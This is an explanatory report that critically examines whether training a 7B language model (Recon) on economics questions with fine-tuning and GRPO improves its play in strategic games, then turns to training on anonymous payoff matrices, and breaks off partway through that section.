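# Does training on single-answer reasoning problems make language models better at strategic games?

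## Single-answer training, strategic games and what counts as transfer

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Developers then adjust it in post-training. Much of post-training is now single-answer training, in which the model works on problems with a checkable answer, such as a competition question in mathematics or a textbook exercise in economics. The model may try the same problem many times, but each attempt consists of one question, one answer and a mark, with no further exchange.

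A strategic game differs from a single-answer problem because what each player gets depends on both players' moves. It isn't obvious that practice on single-answer problems should help with games, though both seem to need careful reasoning about consequences. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) tested this by training a model called Recon on economics problems and then having it play games. Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, so if the economics training improves Recon's play, that counts as transfer.

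### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Given a problem and its solution, training raises the probability, token by token, that the model would write that solution. People can write the solutions, but *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that good ones are hard to get in quantity. Researchers often have a stronger model write them instead. Zhou and colleagues did this and kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer. SFT itself doesn't check whether an answer is right, so it gives the model no credit for a correct solution that differs from the one in the data.

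Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by checking its answers, without giving it worked solutions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named the method in *Tulu 3* (2024). *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the training program draws a question, the model writes several candidate solutions, and a verifier scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program then updates the model's parameters to make the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Lambert and colleagues used roughly 30,000 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems, for which the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. A correct answer scored 10 points and a wrong one scored 0, with a penalty if the model drifted too far from where it started.

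Zhou and colleagues used a variant called GRPO, which scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for all the answers to the same question, and dividing by the spread of those rewards. If the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, every answer scores zero, so the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right.

### One answer and many moves

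For a reward of this kind, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the objective as

$$J_{\text{one}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a question from a fixed set $P_0$, $y$ is the answer the model $\pi_\theta$ (with parameters $\theta$) writes, and $r$ is the mark. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the average mark.

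For tasks with several turns, Zhang, Geng and colleagues replace the single mark with a sum:

$$J_{\text{many}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

At turn $t$ the model faces position $s_t$ and makes move $a_t$. $R$ is the reward for that turn, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. Set $T=1$ and the first formula comes back, for a given question. For a game in which players take turns, it helps to write the opponent in as well:

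$$b_t\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,b_t).$$

The opponent sees the model's move and replies with $b_t$ according to some strategy $\mu$. The rules $f$ then determine the next position.

The first difference is where the positions come from. In the first formula, $P_0$ does not contain $\theta$, so the model's answer to question 12 has no effect on question 13. In a game, every position after the first depends partly on the model's own earlier moves. A model that opens badly spends the rest of the game in bad positions, which may be of a kind no textbook covers.

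The reward also comes late. In the two-player games that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, use for training, every move earns zero until the game ends, and then the result is 1, 0 or −1. This is partly a difference of degree, since a single answer may also run to thousands of tokens before anyone marks it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical single answers at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while tasks in which a model acts over many turns run to between 10 and more than 100 turns, and often past 100,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same share of credit. Zhang calls this crude but workable for shorter answers. Over a long episode, one wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it. (Tic-tac-toe, with at most five moves a side, is much less troublesome in this respect than a long software task.)

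The first formula also has no counterpart to $\mu$. A task can have many turns without having an opponent. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the command "go south" takes the player to a garden. The same command will lead there next time, but an opponent may answer the same move differently, and a strategy that beats one opponent can lose to another. In Liu and colleagues' work, the opponent is a copy of the model being trained, so it also changes with every update. Zhu and colleagues extend their mathematical guarantees to tasks with several turns, but only where the environment follows stable rules.

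None of this proves that single-answer training can't help. In a game like chess, we can treat each position as a question about the best move. A model that answered correctly in every position would play perfectly against any opponent. But that would require correct answers to far more questions than a textbook contains, and we can't use the formulas to work out how many a given model would get right.

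### Best replies, equilibrium and working backwards

A payoff matrix is a table of what each player gets for every combination of actions. In the one below, two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunter A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
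| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B hunts stag, A's best reply is stag, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If B hunts hare, A's best reply is hare, for a payoff of 3 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best reply, so no player gains by changing only their own strategy. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. The second is worse for both players but is still an equilibrium. In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium requires the players to randomise.

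When players take turns and can see what has happened, there is a more direct method. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define backward induction as starting with the last moves of the game, finding the best one for the player concerned, and then treating that choice as settled while working back towards the start. Take a game of up to three moves, in which each player can stop or continue:

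```
A --continue--> B --continue--> A --continue--> (4, 6)
|               |               |
stop            stop            stop
|               |               |
(2, 1)          (1, 4)          (5, 3)
```

At the last move, A prefers 5 to 4 and stops. B can foresee this, so at the second move B compares 4 for stopping with 3 for continuing, and stops. A can foresee that too, so at the first move A compares 2 for stopping with 1 for continuing, and stops. The right first move therefore depends on what A would do at the last move, even though play never reaches it.

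Both players would have preferred (5, 3) to the equilibrium outcome of (2, 1), and in experiments with longer games of this type, relatively few people stop at the first move. If B tends to continue, A does better by continuing too and collecting 5. Equilibrium play is the best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, but not necessarily to other opponents.

### Types of game

Games differ in whether players move at the same time or take turns, whether any information is hidden, and whether the players' interests are wholly opposed. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, while in a game with mixed interests, both can gain or both can lose.

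| Game | Moves | Information | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma | Simultaneous | Known payoffs | Mixed |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Simultaneous | Known payoffs | Zero-sum |
| Sealed-bid auction | Simultaneous | Hidden valuations | Mixed |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card poker) | Sequential | Hidden cards | Zero-sum |
| Negotiation over goods | Sequential | Hidden valuations | Mixed |
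| Nim, Connect Four, chess | Sequential | Full | Zero-sum |

In economics, "complete information" means that players know the rules and one another's payoffs, as in the Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory*, so poker can be a game of complete information even though it has hidden cards. Work on language models often uses the phrase for games in which nothing is hidden, which this report calls "full information" games.

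*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had language models play ten games against conventional programs. In the games with full information and no chance, the models of that time almost always lost to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a program that estimates how good a move is by playing out many random continuations. They were competitive in games with hidden information or dice. This may be partly because luck sometimes lets a weaker player win, whereas in Connect Four the opponent can exploit every mistake. An average over all ten games can hide these differences.

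### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near when the new task shares the format and method of the training, and far when it shares only some underlying skill. For a model trained on economics questions, answering new economics questions is near transfer, though one might call it ordinary generalisation instead. Negotiating with another player is far transfer, because the format has changed and there is now an opponent.

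Single-answer training may not help even with new questions of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLVR can specialise a model to its training examples. However, in four domains, including mathematics and programming, they derive a guaranteed minimum for a trained model's accuracy on new questions of the same kind, and this minimum is 9–51% above the untrained model's accuracy. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of question, for which their method requires testing the model on marked examples. A good score on held-out exam questions is therefore weak evidence about performance in games.

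Under the definition, the training must also cause the improvement. A model that plays well after training may have played well before it, so it has to be compared with the same model before training, under the same prompt and against the same opponent.

### Three ways to measure play

The simplest measure is the win rate against a fixed opponent. Duan and colleagues had each side start half of the games, since moving first is often an advantage. The meaning of a win rate depends heavily on the opponent. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four. Each model won all ten of its games against a player who moved at random, and none of its ten against MCTS. Training could noticeably improve such a model without changing either win rate. *OptiArena* (2026) therefore scores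 individual moves in Connect Four when win rates stay at zero. Ten games is also a small sample. Rada and Lisý's 95% interval for ten wins out of ten extends down to a true win rate of 72%, so one extra win in ten is weak evidence that a model has improved.

A second measure is how often a game ends in a Nash equilibrium when the model plays against itself. Zhou and colleagues interpret a higher frequency as a sign that the model is better at anticipating the other player's incentives, but there are other possible explanations. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is for both sides to defect, a model that always defects gets a perfect score without considering the payoffs. Two copies of a model also tend to behave alike, which makes coordination easier than it would be with a different model. The measure gives both equilibria of the stag hunt the same score, and it covers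 only the moves actually played, so if A stops at the first move of the tree above, we learn nothing about what B would have done. Exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply, is a finer measure where researchers can compute it.

Per-move optimality is the share of a player's moves that a perfect player could also have chosen. Rada and Lisý compute it with minimax, which is backward induction for zero-sum games. They leave out positions where every legal move is equally good, such as a lost position in Nim, because any move there would count as optimal, however weak the player. The six small and mid-sized models they tested scored between 88% and 99.5% on tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

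This measure counts good moves even in games that the model goes on to lose, which makes it useful for detecting small improvements. But it needs a solver, and it counts all mistakes equally, even though a single one may forfeit a won game. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) show the size of that problem in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, which tested 12 models on 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate. With the board shown throughout, the models opened with the reference move, usually a chess engine's first choice, in 26.1% of trials, but won only 13.9% of the games that began that way.

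Comparing a model before and after training is also difficult because each version is scored on the positions its own play led to, and those may not be equally hard. A researcher can avoid this by giving both versions the same list of positions, but then the test is a set of single-answer questions again.

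## Training on economics problems and testing in games

Zhou and colleagues built Recon from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek had already trained this model to imitate the reasoning of the company's much larger model R1, so it wrote out long chains of reasoning even before Recon's training began. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further single-answer training on a model that has already had plenty of it.

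### The training questions

Most of the questions come from *STEER*, a benchmark of economic rationality. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) divided rational decision-making into many small skills and scored 14 language models on them. The benchmark has about 600,000 multiple-choice questions in 48 categories. Zhou and colleagues added questions from three other collections, which require a model to put economic events in order, judge whether one event implies another, or find the equilibria of a payoff matrix with three actions per player.

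The researchers first tested six models on 50 questions from each category and kept the 15 categories with the most errors. Before training, the model they started with got only about 22% right on "enforceability" (whether players can sustain a deal in a game they repeat forever) and on "trigger strategies" (threats to punish anyone who stops cooperating). The researchers drew more of the 1,800 training questions from categories with more errors. Another 300 questions, 20 from each category, formed the test set.

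| Subject | Categories (training questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games | Enforceability (250), trigger strategies (250), feasible payoffs (150) | 650 |
| Sequential games | Backward induction (250) | 250 |
| Payoff matrices | Nash equilibrium without randomising (100), "perfectly transparent" equilibrium (100) | 200 |
| Auctions and hidden information | Risk in auctions (150), Bayes-Nash equilibrium (50) | 200 |
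| Behavioural biases | Endowment effect (75), certainty effect (75), time inconsistency (25) | 175 |
| Collective decisions | Budget balance (50), majority voting (25) | 75 |
| Logic about economic events | Ordering events (150), cause and effect (100) | 250 |

The first four rows, which cover games and auctions, add up to 1,300 questions, or 72% of the training set, so "economics" is a slightly misleading label. The questions still count as single-answer training, but a model that has worked through 250 exercises in backward induction has already practiced a method for solving small game trees.

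### Alex and Taylor

Zhou and colleagues print one of the backward-induction questions in full. Two investors, Alex and Taylor, take turns to decide whether to finalise a deal, and the question asks what Alex should do in the first round. With the payoffs rounded, and Alex's listed first, the game looks like this:

```
Alex --continue--> Taylor --pass back--> Alex --either choice--> (99,028, 83,676)
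|                  |
finalise           finalise
|                  |
(31,710, 70,026)   (36,394, 47,403)
```

We work backward from the third round, where Alex can finalise or let the corporation set the terms. Both give the same payoffs, so it doesn't matter which Alex picks. In the second round, Taylor passes the decision back because that gives 83,676, compared with 47,403 for finalising. In the first round, Alex continues because that gives 99,028 rather than 31,710. The answer is option 2.

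However, a model could work out much more quickly that Alex should continue, without considering Taylor's choices, because every payoff Alex could receive after the first round is higher than 31,710. It could also guess, since there are only two options.

The sample question from the training set also has a shortcut. Two firms choose in every period whether to compete on price or collude. If the rival colludes, a firm earns 98,183 by colluding and 77,043 by competing. If the rival competes, the firm earns 56,331 by colluding and 43,335 by competing. Colluding earns more in both cases, so colluding forever is an equilibrium even without the threat of punishment, which is usually the point of a question about repeated games.

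We can't tell from two samples how many of the 1,800 questions have shortcuts like these. But training rewards the right option however the model reaches it, and on these two questions the model could reach it without looking ahead.

### Imitation first, then rewards

For the SFT stage, a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions and answered 868 of the 1,800 training questions (48%) correctly. Zhou and colleagues kept every solution with a correct final answer without checking the reasoning, so on a two-option question a badly reasoned solution passed about half the time. Training ran for 2,700 steps with eight examples each, or about 25 passes through the 868 solutions. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, leaves the original ones unchanged, and takes less compute than training the whole model.

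They then continued from the resulting model, Recon-SFT, with GRPO on the full set of questions. For a question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$, and training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big\{w_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big\}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

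$A_i$ is the relative score of answer $i$ within its group, and $r_i$ is its reward. The ratio $w_i$ is the probability of that answer under the current model $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the slightly older version that generated it. Clipping limits each update by removing any further gain once an above-average answer has become more likely, or a below-average answer less likely, by a fraction $\epsilon$. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference model.

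The rewards run from +5 to −5:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the correct option | +5 |
| Right option number, wrong text | +2 |
| Wrong option | −3 |
| Broken format, such as a final answer placed inside the reasoning | −4 |
| No answer that the program can extract | −5 |

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the Alex and Taylor question, three exactly right and five wrong. The mean reward is (3 × 5 − 5 × 3)/8 = 0 and the standard deviation is √15, about 3.9. Each right answer then gets a relative score of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77, so training makes "continue" more likely and "finalise" less likely.

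With marks of 0 and 1, the model would learn nothing from a question it always gets wrong, but with this scale it can still learn formatting. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but six have the proper format and two don't. The mean mark is −3.25, so the six properly formatted answers score above average and become more likely. GRPO therefore trains the model in formatting as well as economics, which matters for how we interpret the game results.

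Zhou and colleagues also tried GRPO directly on the starting model, but training did not fully converge, so no version of Recon learned from rewards alone.

### Results on new questions

The starting model got 145 of the 300 test questions right (48.3%), and Recon-SFT got 179 right (59.7%). Zhou and colleagues report 186 right answers and a score of 63.0% for the final model, but 186 out of 300 is 62.0%. If the count is correct, GRPO added seven right answers, or 2.3 percentage points, instead of the 3.3 they report.

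SFT raised the score by 11.3 points, which is probably more than chance alone would produce. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 4 points. The extra gain from GRPO is smaller than one standard error. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could be more precise, but that would require the individual answers.

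All this is near transfer at best.

### Playing against itself

In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) put together ten small games with known payoffs, five with simultaneous moves and five in which players take turns. Zhou and colleagues had each version of their model play each of these games against itself 20 times, with some randomness in its choices, and counted how often play ended in a Nash equilibrium.

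| Game | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Wait-Go | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Duopoly (six actions a side) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Escalation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Monopoly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hot-Cold | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Draco | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
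| Trigame | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Mean** | **0.59** | **0.625** | **0.685** |

The starting model reached an equilibrium in 118 of 200 games, and the final model in 137. Of the 19 extra equilibria, eight came from Wait-Go, six from Hot-Cold, and five from the other eight kinds of game combined.

Wait-Go is about two drivers at a junction:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
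| **A goes** | 2, 0 | −4, −4 |

The scored equilibria are the outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits, which makes the game an awkward test for a model playing itself. If both copies independently go with the same probability $p$, they make opposite moves with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. We'd expect a score of 0.25 if the model nearly always made the same choice, and the score could rise to 0.5 simply because the model became less predictable.

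That wouldn't be better play, either. Two drivers who each toss a coin reach a scored equilibrium half the time, but crash a quarter of the time, and average −0.5 each. Two drivers who always wait never reach one and average 0. (The game also has an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, going one time in three. Players who followed it exactly would score only 4/9.)

Recon scored 14 and 13 out of 20, but two players tossing coins would score 13 or more about 13% of the time. The copies may also have used their labels to tell themselves apart. Hua and colleagues call the players Alice and Bob, and a model that tends to send Alice first would do well. In either case, the jump is hard to read as evidence that the model got better at anticipating an opponent.

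Hot-Cold is better evidence. Alice moves, Bob sees her move and replies, and the game ends:

```
Alice --1--> Bob --1--> (3, 2)
             Bob --2--> (2, 3)
Alice --2--> Bob --1--> (1, 4)
             Bob --2--> (4, 1)
```

Alice should choose move 1, because Bob then prefers 3 to 2 and leaves her with 2. If she chooses move 2, hoping for the 4 in the last row, Bob prefers 4 to 1 and leaves her with 1. Reaching the equilibrium therefore depends on thinking about Bob's reply. The model succeeded 13 times out of 20 before training and 19 out of 20 after. The backward-induction exercises cover this sort of calculation, so this is where we would most expect a gain.

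Trigame goes one level deeper, with Alice moving again after Bob. One branch offers her a payoff of 20, but Bob would not let play reach it, because he gets 3 there and can get 4 by moving elsewhere. Backward induction leads instead to (4, 10), in the other half of the tree. If training had taught the model to work backwards through trees in general, its score on Trigame should have risen, but it fell from 13 out of 20 to 10, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The model's score did rise on Draco, which has as many levels, from 15 to 18. But Draco's equilibrium pays both players 5, and no outcome pays either of them more, so a model could find it by looking for the highest payoffs.

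The scoring counts mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as success, although two players who defect get 1 each and two who cooperate get 3 each. The trained model's perfect score therefore means that its two copies got the worse of these two outcomes every time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training of this kind could help align models towards "cooperative and rational" behaviour. Their result in this game is evidence that it makes models rational in the game theorist's sense, but also evidence against the claim that it makes them cooperative.

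Hua and colleagues partly dealt with this sort of problem by reporting both how often players reached any equilibrium and how often they reached the one better for both. The two figures can differ widely. In the stag hunt without negotiation, Claude 3 Opus reached an equilibrium in nine of ten trials, but never the better one. Zhou and colleagues report only one figure per game, so we can't tell whether Recon's rise from 0.50 to 0.60 in the stag hunt came from more pairs choosing stag or more pairs choosing hare. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, that tests built around Nash equilibrium overlook how deeply a model reasons and don't reveal why it behaves as it does.

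### Playing against GPT-4o-mini

Zhou and colleagues also tested each version of their model against a different opponent, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Each version played ten matches against it in each of the ten games in GTBench.

| Game | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (a board game with pawns) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Connect Four | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
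| Sealed-bid auction | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Liar's dice | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Negotiation | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Nim | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pig (a dice game) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Mean** | **0.49** | **0.53** | **0.56** |

The final model won 56 of 100 matches, compared with 49 for the starting model. It won more matches in five games, the same number in two, and one fewer in each of Connect Four, Pig and tic-tac-toe. Zhou and colleagues name negotiation and Breakthrough as the largest gains, with two extra wins each, but the model won four more matches in Kuhn poker.

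They argue that negotiation and Breakthrough both demand "extended look-ahead", and that memorised patterns couldn't explain the improvement. But scores fell in Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, which also demand look-ahead. Each of these changes is only one or two matches out of ten, which is weak evidence for any explanation.

There is also some reason to doubt the Kuhn poker result. In this game, each player gets one card and can bet or pass. Duan and colleagues' original scoring for zero-sum games counts a win as 1 however many chips were at stake. A player who always bets and never folds wins whenever they hold the higher card or the opponent folds. They win at least half of all hands on average, but this is a poor way to play for money, since it means calling with the worst card. A higher win rate could therefore come from better poker or just from more betting. Zhou and colleagues also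 tested an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for comparison. It won 70% of its Kuhn poker matches too, so Recon only matched a model with no special training in reasoning.

The perfect scores in the prisoner's dilemma are easier to explain. A player who always testifies never serves a longer sentence than the other player. Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4 stayed silent more often than an open model trained on code, and suggested that GPT-4's training on human preferences might be the reason. If GPT-4o-mini also tends to stay silent, a model that always testifies will beat it, which could explain why all three versions of Zhou and colleagues' model won every match.

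### How much could be chance

To see how much these means could vary by luck, let $p_g$ be the starting model's score in game $g$, $q_g$ the final model's score, and $n$ the number of trials per game. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{10}\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{10}\frac{p_g(1-p_g)+q_g(1-q_g)}{n}}.$$

In Wait-Go, for example, the starting model contributes 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to the sum and the final model 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Adding up all ten games gives:

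| | Self-play | Against GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per game, $n$ | 20 | 10 |
| Sum of $p_g(1-p_g)$ | 1.440 | 1.45 |
| Sum of $q_g(1-q_g)$ | 1.153 | 1.58 |
| Standard error | √(2.593/20)/10 = 0.036 | √(3.03/10)/10 = 0.055 |
| Difference in means | 0.095 | 0.070 |
| Difference ÷ standard error | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.18 |

The 9.5-point gain in self-play is larger than sampling noise would be likely to produce, though not by a wide margin. The 7-point gain against GPT-4o-mini may be real, but two equally good models would often differ by that much. With 50 matches per game, which is Duan and colleagues' own standard, the standard error would have been about 2.5 points, and a 7-point gain would have been fairly convincing.

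The self-play gain is harder to divide between the two stages of training. SFT added 3.5 points (standard error 3.8) and GRPO added another 6 (standard error 3.6), so neither gain is clear by itself. Without Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, the average gain in the remaining eight games is 3.1 points (standard error 3.9). This is a harsh test, since dropping the two best results after seeing them would make almost any experiment look weaker. Still, it shows that the evidence for a general improvement across games, rather than in those two, is weak.

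The calculation also slightly understates the uncertainty, because the formula assigns none to a score of 0 or 1. A bigger omission is variation between training runs. Zhou and colleagues report one run of each stage, and a second run with the questions in a different order would produce a somewhat different model. Measuring this variation would require more training runs rather than more matches.

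### Why it might have worked

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. In one, they conjecture that the training format builds a habit of thinking before acting that the model can reuse with an opponent. In training, the model always reasons before committing to one answer, and a player in a game also has to consider possible lines of play before committing to one move.

DeepSeek had already trained the starting model to reason first and answer afterwards, so this format can't explain the whole difference between the model before and after the economics training. Extra practice may have made the model follow the format more reliably. If so, practice on chemistry questions in the same format should have worked just as well, but nobody has trained a model that way to compare.

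The other explanation is what they call an "equilibrium prior". GRPO rewards only correct final answers. They argue that the easiest way to get them is to plan backwards and discard moves that can't be best, and that over thousands of problems this becomes a bias towards mutual best replies, which then appears in games.

The largest gains came from imitating QwQ-32B's solutions during SFT, before the model had received any reward. Wait-Go rose from 0.25 to 0.70 during SFT, then fell to 0.65 during GRPO. Hot-Cold rose from 0.65 to 0.90 during SFT, then to 0.95 during GRPO. Across these two games, SFT added 14 equilibria and GRPO made no net difference. The whole rise in Kuhn poker also came during SFT. Rewarding correct answers might well still make a model more inclined to play equilibria, since many of the correct answers in the training set are equilibria.

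The self-play gains from GRPO itself were more spread out, with one to three extra equilibria in each of seven games. Some of these gains only made up for losses during SFT. In Escalation, for instance, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.85 after SFT, then rose to 1.00 after GRPO. An equilibrium prior could explain this pattern, but so could the model making fewer mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues also compare how the two trained versions reasoned in one game of Draco. The final model set out the game tree and named backward induction and subgame-perfect equilibrium (strategies that form an equilibrium from every point in the tree onwards). Recon-SFT went through the payoffs less formally and suggested that Bob might be trying to minimise Alice's reward. Both chose the right move. The comparison rests on a single example from each model, with none from the starting model, DeepSeek's original, which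 may already have mentioned backward induction.

Several more ordinary explanations fit the results at least as well. The simplest is that the training questions resemble the test games. The backward-induction exercises describe small trees with payoffs at the ends, as the sequential self-play games do, and the equilibrium exercises use payoff matrices. Self-play on Hot-Cold is therefore quite near transfer, even though, as Zhou and colleagues stress, the model never saw these particular games in training. The matches against GPT-4o-mini are farther from the training questions, and the gain in those matches is within the noise.

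The choice of teacher model may matter more than the subject of the problems. In SFT, the model was trained on 868 solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoner that may check its work more carefully or consider more cases. QwQ-32B's solutions to algebra problems might have taught the same habits. Zhou and colleagues did not test QwQ-32B in the games, so we don't know how well it plays or whether the trained model came to play like it.

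Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. GRPO penalises answers that a program can't read, and a game program has to read the model's moves. Duan and colleagues count only "valid" matches, in which every move is legal, and replay the rest. In their tests, only 58% of one open model's Breakthrough matches were valid when it reasoned step by step. Zhou and colleagues report no such figures for Recon. If they counted an illegal or unreadable move as a loss, better formatting would have raised the win rate without any improvement in strategy, and Breakthrough is one of the games in which Recon improved. If they followed Duan and colleagues' rule, formatting would explain little of the improvement in those matches, though unreadable answers could still have lowered the starting model's score in self-play.

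A control experiment would do much to separate these possibilities. It would use the same starting model, teacher and number of training steps, but with questions from a subject unrelated to strategy. If that model improved as much in the games, it would suggest that the economics content wasn't needed for the improvement. Zhou and colleagues compare Recon with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached equilibrium in 35% of self-play games and won 40% of its matches, and they take this as evidence that reasoning ability helps. It may well help, but the models have different training histories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the economics questions.

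The paper appears not to have been revised since its first version in May 2025, and no independent replication of the game results seems to have come out. The nearest thing to a follow-up is a project page by a pseudonymous developer, Alogotron (2026), who also trained a 7B model with SFT and then GRPO, using 2,913 game-theory problems. Accuracy on such problems rose from 82% to 94%, and by 27.7 points on the hard ones. That supports the finding that this kind of training improves answers to game-theory questions, which was already in little doubt, but the accuracy figures don't measure play against an opponent.

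Zhou and colleagues published their code and trained Recon on a single GPU, so a small research group should be able to repeat the original experiment with a few training runs on economics, a few on an unrelated subject and 50 matches per game.

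## Learning to solve payoff matrices

Recon's training questions ranged from auctions to voting, so it's hard to tell which of them taught the model anything it could use in a game. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model only to find the equilibrium of a zero-sum payoff matrix. Their matrices are anonymous grids of random numbers, with no story or named actions. A program generates a new matrix each time, so the model can't do well by memorising answers.

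The model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives a payoff matrix and outputs two lists of probabilities, one for each player. It never plays against an opponent, so this is single-answer training. The researchers could change the size of the matrix to test how well the training generalizes.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A zero-sum game needs only one number per cell, the row player's payoff. Call the matrix $A$, the row player's probabilities $p$ and the column player's $q$. Exploitability, the total gain available from best replies, is then

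$$E(A,p,q)=\big[\max_i (Aq)_i-p^{\top}Aq\big]+\big[p^{\top}Aq-\min_j(p^{\top}A)_j\big]=\max_i (Aq)_i-\min_j(p^{\top}A)_j.$$

Here $(Aq)_i$ is the row player's average payoff from always choosing row $i$, and $(p^{\top}A)_j$ is the row player's average payoff if the column player always chooses column $j$. The payoff from the current strategies, $p^{\top}Aq$, cancels out.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't.

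| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

If both players mix evenly, every row and every column averages 0, so $E=0-0=0$. Suppose instead that the row player shows heads 80% of the time while the column player still mixes evenly. The row player still averages 0 and can't do better. But the column player could cut the row player's average to 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 by always showing tails. Exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6.

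Here, a model "solves" a matrix if it finds a rough equilibrium. To compare matrices with different payoffs, Nie and colleagues divide $E$ by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, and count an answer as a success if the result is below 0.10. In matching pennies the gap is 2, so $E$ is divided by 4. The 80% strategy scores 0.15 and fails, but showing heads 69% of the time would score 0.095 and pass. $E$ can never exceed the gap, so the scaled score runs from 0 to 0.5, and the threshold is a fifth of the worst possible score.

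### Named games and anonymous ones

Before training, the model had perfect accuracy on textbook games, but it solved only 34% of anonymous 2×2 matrices, 18% of 3×3 and 2% of 5×5, even with four tries at each. Giving it three solved examples lowered its success on 2×2 matrices to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the answers to famous games but can't compute answers to new ones.

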